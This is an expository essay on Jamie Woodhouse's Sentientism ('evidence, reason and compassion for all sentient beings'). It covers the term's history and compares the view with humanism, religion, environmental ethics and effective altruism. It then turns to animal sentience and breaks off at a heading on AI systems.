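# Jamie Woodhouse's definition of Sentientism: evidence, reason and compassion for all sentient beings

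## What Woodhouse means by Sentientism and where the word comes from

Sentientism is a worldview that Jamie Woodhouse, a British former management consultant, sums up as "evidence, reason and compassion for all sentient beings". He uses it to answer the questions "what's real?" and "who matters?", which open *What is sentientism*, the introduction on his website, Sentientism.info. Sentientists believe whatever evidence and reasoning support, only as firmly as they support it. They extend compassion to every being that can have experiences, which for now means humans and other animals. Woodhouse grants in the introduction that the formula may sound fairly obvious, but adds that most people disagree with it.

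Academic philosophers use the same word, often with a small s, for the narrower view that sentience is what gives a being moral status. This view doesn't require a position on how people should form their beliefs. Sentiocentrism is an even looser term for giving moral consideration to all sentient beings on any grounds, including religious ones. Woodhouse's Sentientism combines sentiocentrism with the rule that people should base their beliefs on evidence and reason.

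Woodhouse came to Sentientism through humanism. Born in 1971, he grew up in a broadly Anglican tradition, became an atheist in his teens and then a humanist, according to *Sentientism interview with Jamie Woodhouse* (Park, 2023). He turned vegetarian at about 25. Many years later, he decided that the same reasoning should have made him vegan. This led him to reconsider humanism and ask why, if he cared about other people because they can suffer and flourish, he should care only about people. He left consultancy in 2017, after 23 years, to work on the idea, according to the podcast Our Hen House.

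### The terms of the formula

In an interview with Greenberg (2022), *Evidence, reason, and compassion for all sentient beings*, Woodhouse said that evidence includes personal experience as well as randomised trials, even the experience of hearing God's voice in prayer. He disputes what people infer from such experiences. Human brains are known to produce them on their own, so he thinks a report of one should only slightly raise anyone's estimate of the probability that a God exists, though he does not put that probability at zero.

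Reason means weighing the evidence. Woodhouse says nobody is quite certain of anything outside formal systems like mathematics, so people should assign probabilities to their beliefs and stay open to revising them. This is mostly what he means by naturalism. It is more a rule for forming beliefs than a list of approved conclusions, so two people can follow it and still disagree.

Almost anyone can claim to respect evidence. Greenberg gave the example of a flat-earther who trusts his own eyes and accuses everyone else of bowing to authority. Woodhouse answered that philosophers and scientists have spent a long time working out standards for good evidence, and that someone willing to argue under those standards is different from someone who declares a belief and calls it evidence. That seems right, but it means you can learn little from a person's claim to respect evidence and have to see how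 they respond to a counter-argument.

Woodhouse sometimes mixes the rule with the conclusions he draws by applying it. When Greenberg pressed him to define naturalism, he began with provisional, probabilistic beliefs and then contrasted natural phenomena with anything beyond physical reality. That contrast is a claim about what exists, which may well be true but has to be justified by applying the rule and can't be part of it.

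In Woodhouse's definition, "compassion" means moral consideration, or counting a being's interests for its own sake when deciding how to act. The word is slightly misleading, since in ordinary English it names a feeling. A person who feels nothing for fish, but won't hurt one without a good reason, still meets this requirement. Woodhouse also sets a baseline, which is that giving a being moral consideration means, at the very least, not needlessly exploiting, harming or killing it.

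The word "needlessly" leaves room for exceptions. Woodhouse told Park that we may well sometimes have to harm or even kill sentient beings, but would then need a strong justification, as we would with humans. The baseline also doesn't demand equality. In Sentientism.info's *Frequently Asked Questions About Sentientism*, he asks for "meaningful" consideration and leaves open whether it must be the same for a chicken as for a child.

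Woodhouse defines sentience as the capacity to have experiences, and calls the negative ones suffering and the positive ones flourishing. These experiences range from physical pain to existential angst and love. The blogger Nugent (2021), in *Why I am a Sentientist*, describes a sentient being as a "living individual" who can perceive or feel things. Woodhouse's definition doesn't require a being to be alive, so he can say that an artificial or alien being would count if it turned out to be sentient. He doesn't list which beings are sentient and leaves that question to science.

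The definition covers experiences in general, but the reasons Woodhouse gives for caring all concern suffering and flourishing, which are experiences with valence (a positive or negative quality). This leaves open whether a being would count if none of its experiences ever felt good or bad. Woodhouse, posting as Jamie, addressed this in *Humanism needs an upgrade... Sentientism?* when a reader mentioned Data, the emotionless android of *Star Trek*. He felt that neutral experience deserves some moral worth, though less than suffering or joy. He also suspected that any sufficiently advanced artificial intelligence would need good and bad experiences to work at all. He offered both opinions with "thoughts welcome", and the definition does not depend on either.

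### A platform with few planks

Woodhouse calls Sentientism a "platform". It specifies only how to form beliefs and who counts morally, so people with different ethical theories can accept it. A utilitarian can accept it and add up suffering and flourishing, while a deontologist, who thinks in terms of duties and rights, can use it to forbid treating any sentient being as a mere means. It is also compatible with virtue ethics and care ethics.

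It is neutral on moral realism too, the view that there are moral truths whatever anyone happens to think. Some sentientists believe that people construct morality. Woodhouse's own position is somewhere in between: he told Greenberg that a universe without sentient beings would contain no morality, but that he is a realist "in a naturalistic sense", because suffering really is bad for whoever undergoes it. On the nature of consciousness he names physicalism, idealism, panpsychism, functionalism and illusionism and picks none of them, on the ground that a being's perspective matters to that being whichever is correct. (Privately he does pick. He thinks sentience is a class of information processing.)

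Sentientism leaves many questions in moral philosophy open. Woodhouse proposed it to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, in a post titled *Does EA need an underlying philosophy?* A commenter named Aidan agreed with nearly all of it but listed questions it doesn't answer: whether to accept consequentialism or deontology, whether moral realism is true, how to act under moral uncertainty, whether to discount the future, and whether pleasures or preferences are what matter. Woodhouse accepted the list. He said he wanted a simple baseline that billions of people could share and had never aimed for a comprehensive moral system.

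Woodhouse told Park that a sentientist would reject nihilism, relativism and divine command theory. Nihilism conflicts with Sentientism because it holds that nobody matters. Relativism does too if it means accepting whatever a group agrees on, since the group may agree that some sentient beings don't count. Divine command theory, which holds that an act is right because God orders it, conflicts with Sentientism even when the orders are kind, because their authority comes from revelation.

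The neutrality is slightly less complete than he claims. In the same FAQ where he declares it, Woodhouse writes that universal compassion undermines retribution, meaning punishment given because it is deserved and not for any good effect. Many deontologists believe in retribution. They could accept both halves of the formula and count the wrongdoer's interests, but still hold that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer. The definition doesn't rule this out, so the rejection of retribution looks like Woodhouse's own view.

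### Why evidence and compassion come as a pair

A person could be committed to evidence and reason without having compassion for all sentient beings, or the reverse. Woodhouse deliberately combines the two. In *All of JamieWoodhouse's Comments + Replies*, a page of his contributions to the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote, "I don't think compassion alone is sufficient".

His case starts from the fact that sentience is a feature of the natural world. A crab either has experiences or doesn't, and people can't find out which from tradition or scripture. Someone who wants to care about every sentient being therefore has to examine the evidence and keep doing so as the science changes. False beliefs also misdirect compassion. Woodhouse told Greenberg that bad things can happen as soon as people rank a deity, a church, a party or a leader above ordinary sentient beings. He even attributed the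 world's suffering to false beliefs instead of failures of compassion, though a year later he blamed both.

This is a good argument that compassion needs evidence about who is sentient and what hurts them. It doesn't establish the broader rule Woodhouse wants, which is to use evidence and reason in every domain. Someone could carefully weigh the evidence on whether crabs feel pain and still believe on faith that a God caused the Big Bang, and Woodhouse concedes that some supernatural beliefs do no harm. To justify the broader rule, he needs his other reason, which is unrelated to compassion: beliefs without evidence are arbitrary and probably false.

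The argument does not work in the opposite direction. Someone could accept every finding about pain in pigs and still not care. She would not be mistaken about the pigs, because no finding about their nerves or behaviour includes the premise that their pain should matter to her. One of Woodhouse's correspondents on the forum suggested that compassion might follow from rationality, provided one takes enough into account. But "taking into account" is ambiguous. Someone who doesn't care can take the pigs' pain into account as a fact, and use it to predict their behaviour very well, but still give it no weight in what she does.

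Woodhouse doesn't really deny this. When Greenberg asked him about a man who says that only his family and friends matter, Woodhouse called the man's boundary arbitrary but hesitated to call it wrong. Greenberg replied that a boundary around every sentient being looked just as arbitrary to him, and that it would be better to appeal to what people already care about. He gave the example that most people think it's bad to torture a random pig for no reason. If they want to be consistent, he said, their moral scope is wider than they realise, and Woodhouse agreed at once.

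Woodhouse also has a thought experiment for the man with the small moral circle, in which the man is given a red button that kills everybody else on the planet. If the man hesitates, strangers do matter to him, and Woodhouse can ask why those strangers matter and others don't. If the man would press it without a thought, Woodhouse is finally willing to call that "wrong", but he has no arguments left that could change the man's mind.

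Elsewhere, Woodhouse argues more briefly that morality is almost by definition concern for the interests and experiences of others, so leaving out any being that has them makes no sense. The definition is not enough to support this conclusion, because a person can accept it and still ask why she should be moral in that sense, or which others it covers.

When Park asked where the principle of universal compassion comes from, Woodhouse answered, "It can just be a choice". Self-interest, reciprocity, the pleasant feeling of behaving well and a wish to be consistent may all help. The argument from consistency is that people who already feel compassion for humans, their pets and a few charismatic wild animals should extend it to other sentient beings. This is the strongest of these reasons and will persuade many people, but it is less persuasive to those who care about their dog because it is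 theirs than to those who care because it can suffer. Sentientists therefore hold the second commitment, universal compassion, independently of the evidence.

### From Lewis to Woodhouse

The word existed before the worldview Woodhouse uses it for. The earliest formal use he has found is in a 1975 paper by Joseph L. Lewis attacking *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Lewis argued that belonging to *Homo sapiens* should count whether or not a being is sentient. He used "intelligent sentientism" for the possible extension of protection to other intelligent life, such as genetically engineered humans or aliens, and did not apply the term to nonhuman animals.

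John Rodman gave the word "sentientism" something like its present meaning in 1977, as an insult. In "The Liberation of Nature?" he complained that Peter Singer, the philosopher of animal liberation, had widened the moral horizon only enough to include most animals and had left everything else "in a state of thinghood". In a passage that Spitz and Trudinger quote, Rodman writes that standing in a clear-cut forest or a dammed canyon is enough to make him uneasy with the idea that human action can affect the welfare of sentient animals alone. The theologian Andrew Linzey also used the word critically in 1980, defining sentientism as an attitude that arbitrarily favours sentient beings over others. Woodhouse accepts the charge of discrimination but denies that it is arbitrary, writing that the discrimination is "for good reason".

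*A New Dimension for Humanism?*, in *The Humanist*, credits Singer and Richard Ryder with developing the term in the 1970s. That may be true of the idea, but it leaves out Rodman. Ryder, a British campaigner who had been writing leaflets against "speciesism" since 1970, later adopted the word for his cause. In *Sentient morality*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Ryder (1991) proposed a morality of "sentientism" based on a creature's capacity for suffering. It would cover sensitive aliens and sentient machines "when they duly appear". The same year he published *Souls and Sentientism* in the journal *Between the Species*. His plainest definition came two years later in *Sentientism*, an essay for *The Great Ape Project*, where he wrote that sentiency should guide our morality "in whatever host it arises".

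Woodhouse maintains that Singer, Ryder and the novelist Brigid Brophy meant a naturalistic worldview from the start. The letter partly supports him, since Ryder wanted moral decisions to be rational and science to assess the evidence of sentiency. But this gives science a limited role, and the 1993 definition contains no rule about belief. Woodhouse more or less concedes this when he describes his contribution as a re-casting that extends evidence and reason to all domains and removes particular ethical theories, including Singer's utilitarianism and Ryder's "painism" (which weights suffering more strongly). "Sentiocentrism" could then name the moral half alone.

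Philosophers have not taken up the suggestion. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025), a paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, uses the capitalized word "Sentientism" for the view that all and only sentient individuals have moral status. Woodhouse's formula includes "all" but not "only". He does think that rocks, rivers and ecosystems matter only for their effects on sentient beings, but he says so in his commentary rather than in the formula.

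### How the wording has moved

Woodhouse has also kept adjusting his own definition. His first article, published in *Areo* magazine apparently in 2018, presented Sentientism as a little-known philosophy, and his forum post announcing it spoke of granting "degrees of moral consideration" to all sentient beings. Sentientism.info's *Resources* page uses the same phrase in its summary of another early article. Sentientism.info's *Is Humanism good enough?* (2020), reposted in May 2020, called Sentientism an "ethical philosophy or worldview" and no longer mentioned degrees. Woodhouse (2026), writing for teachers of religious education, calls it simply a worldview.

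Both changes make sense. "Ethical philosophy" was too narrow because half of the definition is about belief. And a platform that is neutral on whether all sentient beings deserve equal consideration can't include "degrees" in its definition. Woodhouse himself still favoured degrees after removing them from the definition. In 2022, he told Greenberg he would put a human's suffering before a dog's and a dog's before a chicken's.

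Two undated versions of Woodhouse's FAQ differ in a more important way. In Sentientism.info's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Sentientism*, he contrasts Sentientism with "a supernatural or religious worldview". In the other version, he contrasts it with a supernatural or religious *epistemology* that relies on faith, dogmatism or unchallengeable authority, and adds that some religious people form their beliefs naturalistically.

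The version that rejects religious worldviews is almost certainly the older. Several clues support this, though none would be enough alone. Woodhouse labels that version "very much a work in progress". It says "what to care about", much as Nugent's 2021 summary says "what matters", while the other version uses "who", as the 2026 article does. Its baseline mentions harming and killing, while the other adds exploiting, as the site's current introduction does. It also agrees with an old introductory page, Sentientism.info's *What is Sentientism?*, where Woodhouse wrote that Sentientism "rejects supernatural beliefs".

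The wording changed, perhaps more than Woodhouse's own view did, since he was already describing naturalism to Greenberg in 2022 as a way of forming beliefs. The change still affects who counts as a sentientist. The older wording excluded anyone who believes in God, while under the newer one it depends on how the person came to believe and whether they would give up the belief if the evidence went against it.

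## Judging whether a worldview is sentientist: humanism, religion, environmental ethics and effective altruism

A worldview is sentientist by Woodhouse's definition if it commits people to forming their beliefs from evidence and reason, and if its moral scope (the set of beings that get moral consideration) includes all sentient beings and no others.

Woodhouse's formula includes the word "all" but not "only". Someone who cares about every sentient being and also about old trees for their own sake satisfies the formula, though Woodhouse would disagree with them about the trees. The table therefore treats "all" and "only" separately.

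| View | Evidence and reason? | All sentient beings? | Only sentient beings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No position |
| Humanism, as its organisations define it | Yes | Yes, or nearly | Unclear |
| Universal compassion held on faith | No | Yes | Varies |
| Environmental ethics centred on ecosystems | Can do | Doubtful | No |
| Effective altruism | Yes, in deciding how to help | Up to each person | Up to each person |

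The first question is stricter than it looks, because Woodhouse wants people to use evidence and reason in every domain. In an article on Sentientism.info comparing Sentientism with related movements, he points out that an atheist could still believe in fairies and ghosts. Many vegans have roughly the right moral scope but hold supernatural beliefs. The Brights, a movement of people with a naturalistic worldview, meet the standard for belief but have mostly concerned themselves with humans.

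### Humanism

Humanists easily pass the first part. Humanists UK, the national charity, defines a humanist as someone who trusts the scientific method, rejects the supernatural and makes ethical decisions using reason and empathy, with concern for human beings and "other sentient animals". Humanists International, the global federation, uses broader wording in its *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022), which its general assembly ratified in Glasgow. The declaration states that humanists accept a duty of care to all of humanity "and beyond this to all sentient beings".

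So on paper humanism more or less passes the second part of the test too. The British wording covers only animals and would exclude a sentient machine if anyone built one, but the international wording would not. Both texts still put humans first. Humanists UK describes humanists through history as people who placed human welfare "at the centre of their ethical decision making", and the Declaration recommends using science and technology to enhance human well-being. Humanism can put humans first and still pass, since Woodhouse lets sentientists give some beings more weight than others and does so himself.

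His complaint is mostly about what humanists do once they have defined themselves. In "Is Humanism good enough?" on Sentientism.info, he argued that the word "humanism" itself encourages people to focus on one species. He could find only one humanist campaign about animals, which opposed slaughter without pre-stunning, and he suspected that its organisers cared just as much about ending a religious privilege. Most humanists ate animal products, and a few even used humanism to justify mistreating other species. He also tried adding a paragraph about anthropocentrism to Wikipedia's article on humanism, and someone deleted it almost immediately. (The paragraph also promoted Sentientism, which may be why it didn't last.)

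Humanists UK's policy page, *Other animals*, partly answers him by giving animals much more than a passing mention. The charity accepts moral obligations to all animals that can suffer or feel pleasure. It wants governments to fully implement the "Five Freedoms", a set of welfare standards that covers hunger, discomfort, pain, fear and the chance to behave normally. But the standards are for animals under human control and don't mention killing, which Woodhouse's baseline rules out unless there is a need for it. And the charity takes "a special interest" in issues that overlap with its other campaigns. Its example is religious exemptions from welfare law, the campaign Woodhouse had already found.

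Woodhouse returned to the subject in Sentientism.info's *Can Humanists and Atheists Break Free From Human Supremacism?*, where he welcomed the new definitions but still called the movement's centre of gravity "firmly anthropocentric". His example was a video by Andrew Copson, the chief executive of Humanists UK. Woodhouse thought Copson made a compelling case for Sentientism when he discussed suffering in food systems and animal testing. But Copson had opened by defining humanism in terms of human well-being, and he never said that these practices should end.

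Woodhouse states the humanist reply fairly. It holds that most humanists already care about animals and could easily extend the concept to cover sentient machines. The "human" in humanism refers to who does the caring, and humans can care about whomever they like. Humanists also have national organisations, a long intellectual history and a word that people recognise, whereas "Sentientism" is clunky and might split a useful movement. Woodhouse had some sympathy with these arguments, and they made him hesitate before putting effort into the project.

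Three humanists discussed the question in the Humanism Now podcast episode *Jamie Woodhouse on Sentientism plus Humanist Approaches to Asylum Policy*. Alavari Jeevathol, who considers himself both a humanist and a sentientist, said that humanists value the human perspective because it is the one they have, not because they rank humans highest. He wouldn't make veganism a condition of being a humanist, since humanists have no doctrine to enforce. Audrey Simmons was sympathetic but thought Woodhouse was asking whole economies and ways of living to change, which would take generations.

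The host, James Hodgson, thought the biggest challenge to Woodhouse was "let's sort out the human problems first". This is a weak objection to the definition. It may be a good reason for people to spend their time and money on humans, but the baseline mostly requires them not to do certain things to animals, which they can manage while campaigning about something else. Jeevathol made a similar point when he said that people can walk and chew gum at the same time.

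A humanist with the username Advocatus raised a more tactical worry in reply to the forum post that Woodhouse wrote as Jamie. Advocatus said that religious people already think humanists worship themselves, and that sentientists would have to explain that they don't worship animals. Woodhouse answered that he would happily change his tactics, but wouldn't change the philosophy just because it was hard to persuade people to accept it.

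Woodhouse's case about conduct is better than his case about the name. He thinks humanists treat animals better than their neighbours do, but if the word "humanism" made people neglect animals, you might expect humanists to treat them worse. Humanists might do better still under another name, but he has no evidence for that. In any case, the name doesn't affect whether someone's worldview is sentientist. Woodhouse writes that humanists who give moral consideration to other sentient beings "are already sentientists whether they know it or not".

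According to The Humanist, about 40% of an audience of around a thousand UK humanists indicated in a 2019 show of hands that they were vegan or vegetarian, far above the rate in the general population. People cite this figure as evidence that humanists behave better.

This is weak evidence. People who go to humanist events may differ from humanists who stay at home, and someone had to estimate the number of raised hands. Nobody seems to have asked why people had given up meat, and a person who did it for their health hasn't shown any concern for animals. The figure also combines vegetarians and vegans. The Humanist doesn't name the event. The audience sounds large, and Humanists UK (2019) reported that its own convention that year drew "nearly 500" people, but the vote may well have happened somewhere else.

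For comparison, Ipsos Mori interviewed almost 10,000 people face to face in the same summer (The Vegan Society, *The Vegan 2020 Issue 1*, 2020). The interviewers used a fixed question with separate answers for vegans, complete vegetarians and partial vegetarians. Without a similar survey of humanists, we can say only that vegetarians are probably quite common among them. If the 40% figure is right, 60% of that audience were neither vegetarian nor vegan, which rather supports Woodhouse's complaint.

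### Religion and the voice in prayer

Ahimsa, the principle of doing no harm, is central to Buddhism, Hinduism and Jainism, and Woodhouse told Park that he regards it as an ancient source of Sentientism. People who apply it to every sentient being meet the definition's requirement of compassion. They may also meet its requirement of evidence and reason if they accept ahimsa because they have thought about what animals feel, but if they accept it on faith they are sentiocentric, not sentientist. Followers of the same religion can hold the principle for different reasons, so it makes little sense to judge Buddhism or Hinduism as a whole.

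The failure may not matter much in practice. Woodhouse welcomes religious allies, and Sentientism.info lists a podcast episode with the theologian David Clough titled "Religious people and atheists should team up to help animals". He worries more about believers disagreeing over what their religion requires. He told Greenberg that he respects religious reformers but that fundamentalists have the stronger argument because the religious texts support them. If "good" means whatever God has ordered, a believer's compassion for animals depends on a particular reading of the text.

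Greenberg gave him a harder case, in which someone prays and hears the voice of God. He chose prayer over psychedelic drugs because drugs so obviously disturb the brain. To strengthen the example, he supposed that the voice is coherent and seems to know things the person would have trouble knowing. Greenberg doesn't believe in God, but he thought someone with a history like this could reasonably believe on the basis of evidence.

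Since Woodhouse counts such experiences as evidence but gives them very little weight, Greenberg asked whether this was just because of his prior, meaning the probability he gave to God's existence before he heard about the experience. To a large extent it is. The standard rule for updating a belief is

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the experience if God exists ÷ probability of the experience if not).

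Suppose that a person is twice as likely to hear such a voice if God exists. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 ends up at 1 to 500 and still doesn't believe. Someone who starts at even odds ends up at 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. Both have updated correctly. Woodhouse can argue that the second person started far too high, since there is almost no limit to the things people could believe without good evidence. But that is a disagreement about how to apply the rule, and the second person may be as committed to the rule as he is.

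The voice that knows things is different. The ratio in the formula could be huge, because a brain making up a voice would rarely get obscure facts right. Woodhouse said he would remain very sceptical of any belief based on evidence that nobody else could examine, which is reasonable for a feeling of God's presence. But if the voice says where a stranger lost her ring, other people can go and look. If it kept getting such things right under decent controls, Woodhouse would have to raise his estimate by quite a lot, although the voice might still not be God's. A believer who never checks what the voice says, or makes excuses for every mistake, isn't following the evidence.

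Woodhouse has given two answers to whether a religious person can be a sentientist. In his article comparing Sentientism with other movements, he writes that "you can't really be a sentientist if you're not also an atheist". The newer wording of his FAQ on Sentientism.info, though, allows for religious people who reason naturalistically. If both are right, some people form their beliefs in the way he recommends and care about every sentient being but still don't qualify. Atheism would then be a third condition that isn't in the formula "evidence, reason and compassion for all sentient beings".

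His remark about atheism is better read as his view of where the evidence leads. He introduces it with "I'd argue", and he told Greenberg that people can use evidence and reason and still disagree. So the believer can be a sentientist, provided that her confidence follows the evidence and that she wouldn't stop giving moral consideration to some sentient beings because the voice told her to. The first condition is close to evidentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Religion* describes as the view that a belief is justified only if it is "proportioned to the evidence". Some sentientists would be less welcoming. Nugent, for example, puts personal experience alongside faith as one of the "worst and least reliable" ways of finding out what is true.

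A requirement of atheism would also depend on what counts as a god. Greenberg suggested that a powerful being might have made the universe, perhaps a graduate student running a simulation. Woodhouse replied that the student would be a natural phenomenon, then admitted that he might be arguing in a circle by defining God as something outside nature.

Few believers resemble the one in the example. Greenberg and Woodhouse agreed that most people believe in God because adults taught them to as children. Greenberg added that many atheists got their atheism from their parents or from a bad experience that turned them against God, and Woodhouse agreed. Sharing Woodhouse's conclusion isn't enough for these atheists to pass the first part of the test.

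### Environmental ethics

Woodhouse cares about rivers, trees and ecosystems because sentient beings depend on them. He reasons that a being has interests only if it can experience something, and a river can't. Poisoning a river can harm the fish and the people downstream, but on his view it can't wrong the river itself. He told Greenberg that nobody cares about a rock in a valley on a distant planet, because the rock has no interests.

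He treats species in the same way. He told Park that no particular species has intrinsic value, and that he would be comfortable if the populations of farmed species fell towards zero, with sanctuaries looking after the remaining animals. He thinks human extinction would be a shame because good lives would be lost and because humans might one day reduce the suffering of wild animals, but he doesn't value *Homo sapiens* as a species.

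Woodhouse thinks environmentalists tend to make one of two mistakes. Some say they are protecting nature when they are protecting human interests in pretty landscapes and clean air, and they overlook wild and farmed animals. Others value the ecosystem for its own sake, and at the extreme may see humans as a virus and sacrifice sentient beings to the whole. He prefers "compassionate conservation", a movement he associates with Marc Bekoff, whose supporters try to conserve habitats without harming the animals in them.

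Some environmental philosophers defend the second position. Jamieson quotes J. Baird Callicott, who developed Aldo Leopold's "land ethic" and located ultimate value in the "biotic community". On this view, oceans and forests have greater value than individual animals, and some bacteria may deserve more respect than dogs because they do more for the health of nature. The land ethic fails the "only" part of the test. It may also fail the "all" part, which is more serious. If a dog's value depends on its contribution to the community, its interests don't count for their own sake. Someone who adds rivers to the things that matter can still pass the "all" part.

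Rodman's objection, from the 1977 essay that first gave "sentientism" a bad name, is that people like Singer and Woodhouse repeat the mistake they accuse others of. Humans once made reason, which they happened to have, the test of value and treated everything without it as a resource. Changing the test to sentience, which humans also have, lets some animals in, but the rest of nature still has value only as "resources for the well-being of an elite of sentient beings".

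Rodman was right that the boundary has moved and that everything beyond it is still a means to an end, but that doesn't make the new boundary as arbitrary as the old one. A pig can have a bad life even if it can't reason, so people who excluded it for lack of reason were ignoring something that mattered to the pig. It is hard to name anything comparable that a sentientist ignores in a rock. Rodman's own examples, such as the clear-cut forest and the dammed canyon, don't do much to show that the new boundary is arbitrary, because animals live in those places and a sentientist has plenty of reason to feel uneasy there too.

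Katz (2002) gives a clearer example in *The Liberation of Humanity and Nature*, comparing two similar sets of rocks, one that people have drilled, hammered or painted and one that they have left alone. He says that the untouched rocks are free of human domination, and that we can see this without deciding whether rocks are alive or have a good of their own. He applies the idea to climbers who leave metal bolts in wilderness cliffs, and argues that rules should limit the practice. He also imagines a version of Fire Island, near New York, where nobody has ever built anything, and describes the liberation of nature there as letting natural processes go on without human plans.

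Katz explains what it would mean for a rock to be free, but not why its freedom matters. Freeing a prisoner makes the prisoner's life better, but removing the bolts from a cliff makes nothing better for the cliff. Katz could reply that not every wrong needs a victim, and this is probably the root of the disagreement. Woodhouse assumes that morality concerns how things go for someone, whereas Katz and Rodman think people can wrong a thing for which nothing can go well or badly. Neither side can prove its starting point to the other. Woodhouse can at least explain why harming a pig matters, with an explanation that doesn't extend to rocks, while Katz would need a further reason to think that his analogy between human and natural liberation holds.

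Humanists UK's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting* (2019) record a motion to ballot all members on rewriting the definition of humanism. The new definition would have made care for the Earth's "fauna, flora and environment" as important as any other ethical responsibility. The meeting defeated the motion by 120 votes to 24, with 10 abstentions. The vote doesn't prove anthropocentrism, because the minutes give no reasons for it and the motion also involved climate policy and a possible new slogan. A sentientist might have liked the motion's criticism of treating humans as the "primary concern" and still voted against it because it included plants.

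### Effective altruism

Many effective altruists worry about animals, and Woodhouse thought they might like a name for what they already believed. He posted a proposal on their forum titled "Does EA need an underlying philosophy? Could Sentientism be that philosophy?" and asked whether promoting Sentientism might be a useful project for the movement.

Several readers downvoted the post without saying why, and two others argued about whether downvoters owe anyone an explanation. One commenter, Alasdair, objected that both halves of the title betrayed "a lack of basic understanding of effective altruism". Aidan, the commenter who listed the ethical questions that Sentientism leaves open, was kinder and explained the misunderstanding. He said effective altruism is a question and not an ideology, so he didn't want to prescribe the ethics that people must accept before they can care about it.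 He also doubted that Sentientism added much to discussions of ethics, although he called it his favourite answer to the question it tries to answer.

Applying the test supports Aidan's view. Someone can compare malaria charities to find out how to do the most good, and count only humans. An effective altruist can also fail the first part of the test, the commitment to evidence and reason. A Christian who gives to the charities with the best evidence behind them, but believes in the resurrection on faith, uses evidence as effective altruism asks, while Woodhouse requires it in every domain. Woodhouse partly conceded this in *Does EA need an underlying philosophy?*, where he expected disagreement from religiously motivated effective altruists and from those who think that only humans warrant moral consideration. Many effective altruists are sentientists, but the movement as a whole isn't,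 and it would have to turn people away to become so.

Woodhouse defended his simple, common baseline by saying that it might be obvious to effective altruists but not to billions of other people. He argued that many of the problems effective altruists work on are worse because so many people act without evidence or broad compassion. This is a sensible answer to the charge that Sentientism is incomplete, since a baseline doesn't need a theory of population ethics. It is less persuasive as a pitch to effective altruists. If they already accept the baseline, they don't need it themselves, and would want to know how many other people a campaign could persuade, at what cost, and whether those people would then behave differently. Woodhouse could tell them that his Facebook group had members from more than 90 countries, but he had no estimates for any of these questions.

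## Deciding which beings count: animals and possible artificial sentients

Woodhouse's definition leaves the question of which beings are sentient to science. So his short answer in the FAQ on Sentientism.info, "human and non-human animals", is only his reading of the evidence. New findings could add beings to the list or remove them without changing the definition.

### Three lines of evidence

Woodhouse told Greenberg that he is pretty confident of his own sentience because he experiences it from moment to moment. He gave three reasons for thinking other beings are sentient too: they share an evolutionary history with him, they behave and communicate as he does when he is having experiences, and they have a similar architecture, meaning brains and nervous systems that scientists can study with scans and anatomy. He applied the same reasoning to Greenberg, and wasn't 100% sure that Greenberg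 was sentient either.

Woodhouse suggests in the FAQ that sentience began as a rudimentary sense of "how am I doing now?", which helped early animals learn and survive. If our distant ancestors had it, their other descendants may well have inherited it, so shared evolutionary history matters when judging which animals are sentient.

Mammals do well on all three counts. A dog with a cut paw yelps, limps and licks the wound. It is fairly closely related to us and has a similar brain. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, Woodhouse's podcast guest in Sentientism's *Christof Koch and IIT*, described the mammalian hardware as "basically all the same". You could still doubt that the dog feels anything, but most of your reasons would also apply to other people.

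Insects are harder to judge because they are much more distantly related to us and have far fewer neurons. Koch estimates that a human has 100,000 times as many as a bee. But bees recognise faces and communicate by dancing, and although they have no cortex, Koch thinks that another structure with similar connections serves the same function. In OpenGlobalRights' *From Human rights to sentient rights*, Woodhouse wrote that current science indicates that most insects are sentient. He told Greenberg only that some appear to be sentient and that the simplest need more research. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because insects vary so much that the abilities of bees are little evidence that lice are sentient.

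Sponges are animals and share some of our ancestry, but they have no brain or nervous system. Woodhouse thinks we can be highly confident, on scientific grounds, that they aren't sentient, so "animals" only roughly describes the beings he counts. He also excludes plants because, although they can behave in complex ways and even communicate, they don't appear to have the right architecture for processing information. So when behaviour and architecture conflict, he goes with architecture. That seems sensible for plants, though it assumes we know roughly which architecture sentience needs.

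All three tests measure resemblance to humans. Woodhouse admits that this risks anthropocentrism, though he isn't sure where else anyone could start. An octopus could have rich experiences and still score badly on ancestry, because its lineage split from ours very long ago. Although resemblance to humans is good evidence of sentience, the lack of it is much weaker evidence that a being isn't sentient.

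### The benefit of the doubt

Woodhouse gives the benefit of the doubt even to some animals that he thinks are unlikely to be sentient. The FAQ attributes this policy to "many sentientists", but the definition requires only that people's confidence match the evidence.

The usual argument for such a policy is that one mistake is worse than the other. If people treat a sentient being as an object, they may hurt it terribly, whereas if they treat an object as sentient, they mostly waste some effort. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that this argument can support either of two policies. One is to follow ordinary expected value, which justifies accepting a loss of 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, because the expected loss is 10. The other is to be more cautious than expected value justifies, for example by accepting a loss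 of 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, where the expected loss is only 5.

Woodhouse doesn't say which policy he means, and for one beetle on a path it hardly matters, because stepping around it costs almost nothing. It matters more for insects in bulk. There are about 10^19 of them. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad experiences, together they have as much as

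10^19 × 10^-6 = 10^13 humans,

which is over a thousand times the human population. Even if you gave this only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise counted insects for nothing, they would outweigh us about twelve to one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that anyone who makes moral concern proportional to this capacity may have to put insects first. One of them is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve their usual priority, while the other would sooner change the principle. Woodhouse's definition doesn't force the choice, because it requires people to count insects but not to add them up.

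The benefit of the doubt also needs a lower limit, or it would extend to rocks. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose work Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, proposes limiting it to what he calls "sentience candidates". A candidate must have a realistic chance of sentience that would be irresponsible to ignore, and people must know enough about it to identify what might harm it and design precautions. Birch includes all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs, and human foetuses from the second trimester. Woodhouse also thinks that sentience begins somewhere between conception and birth. He says Sentientism can help people decide how much consideration to give a foetus at each stage, but can't settle how to balance its interests against the mother's.

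### Applying the evidence to an AI system

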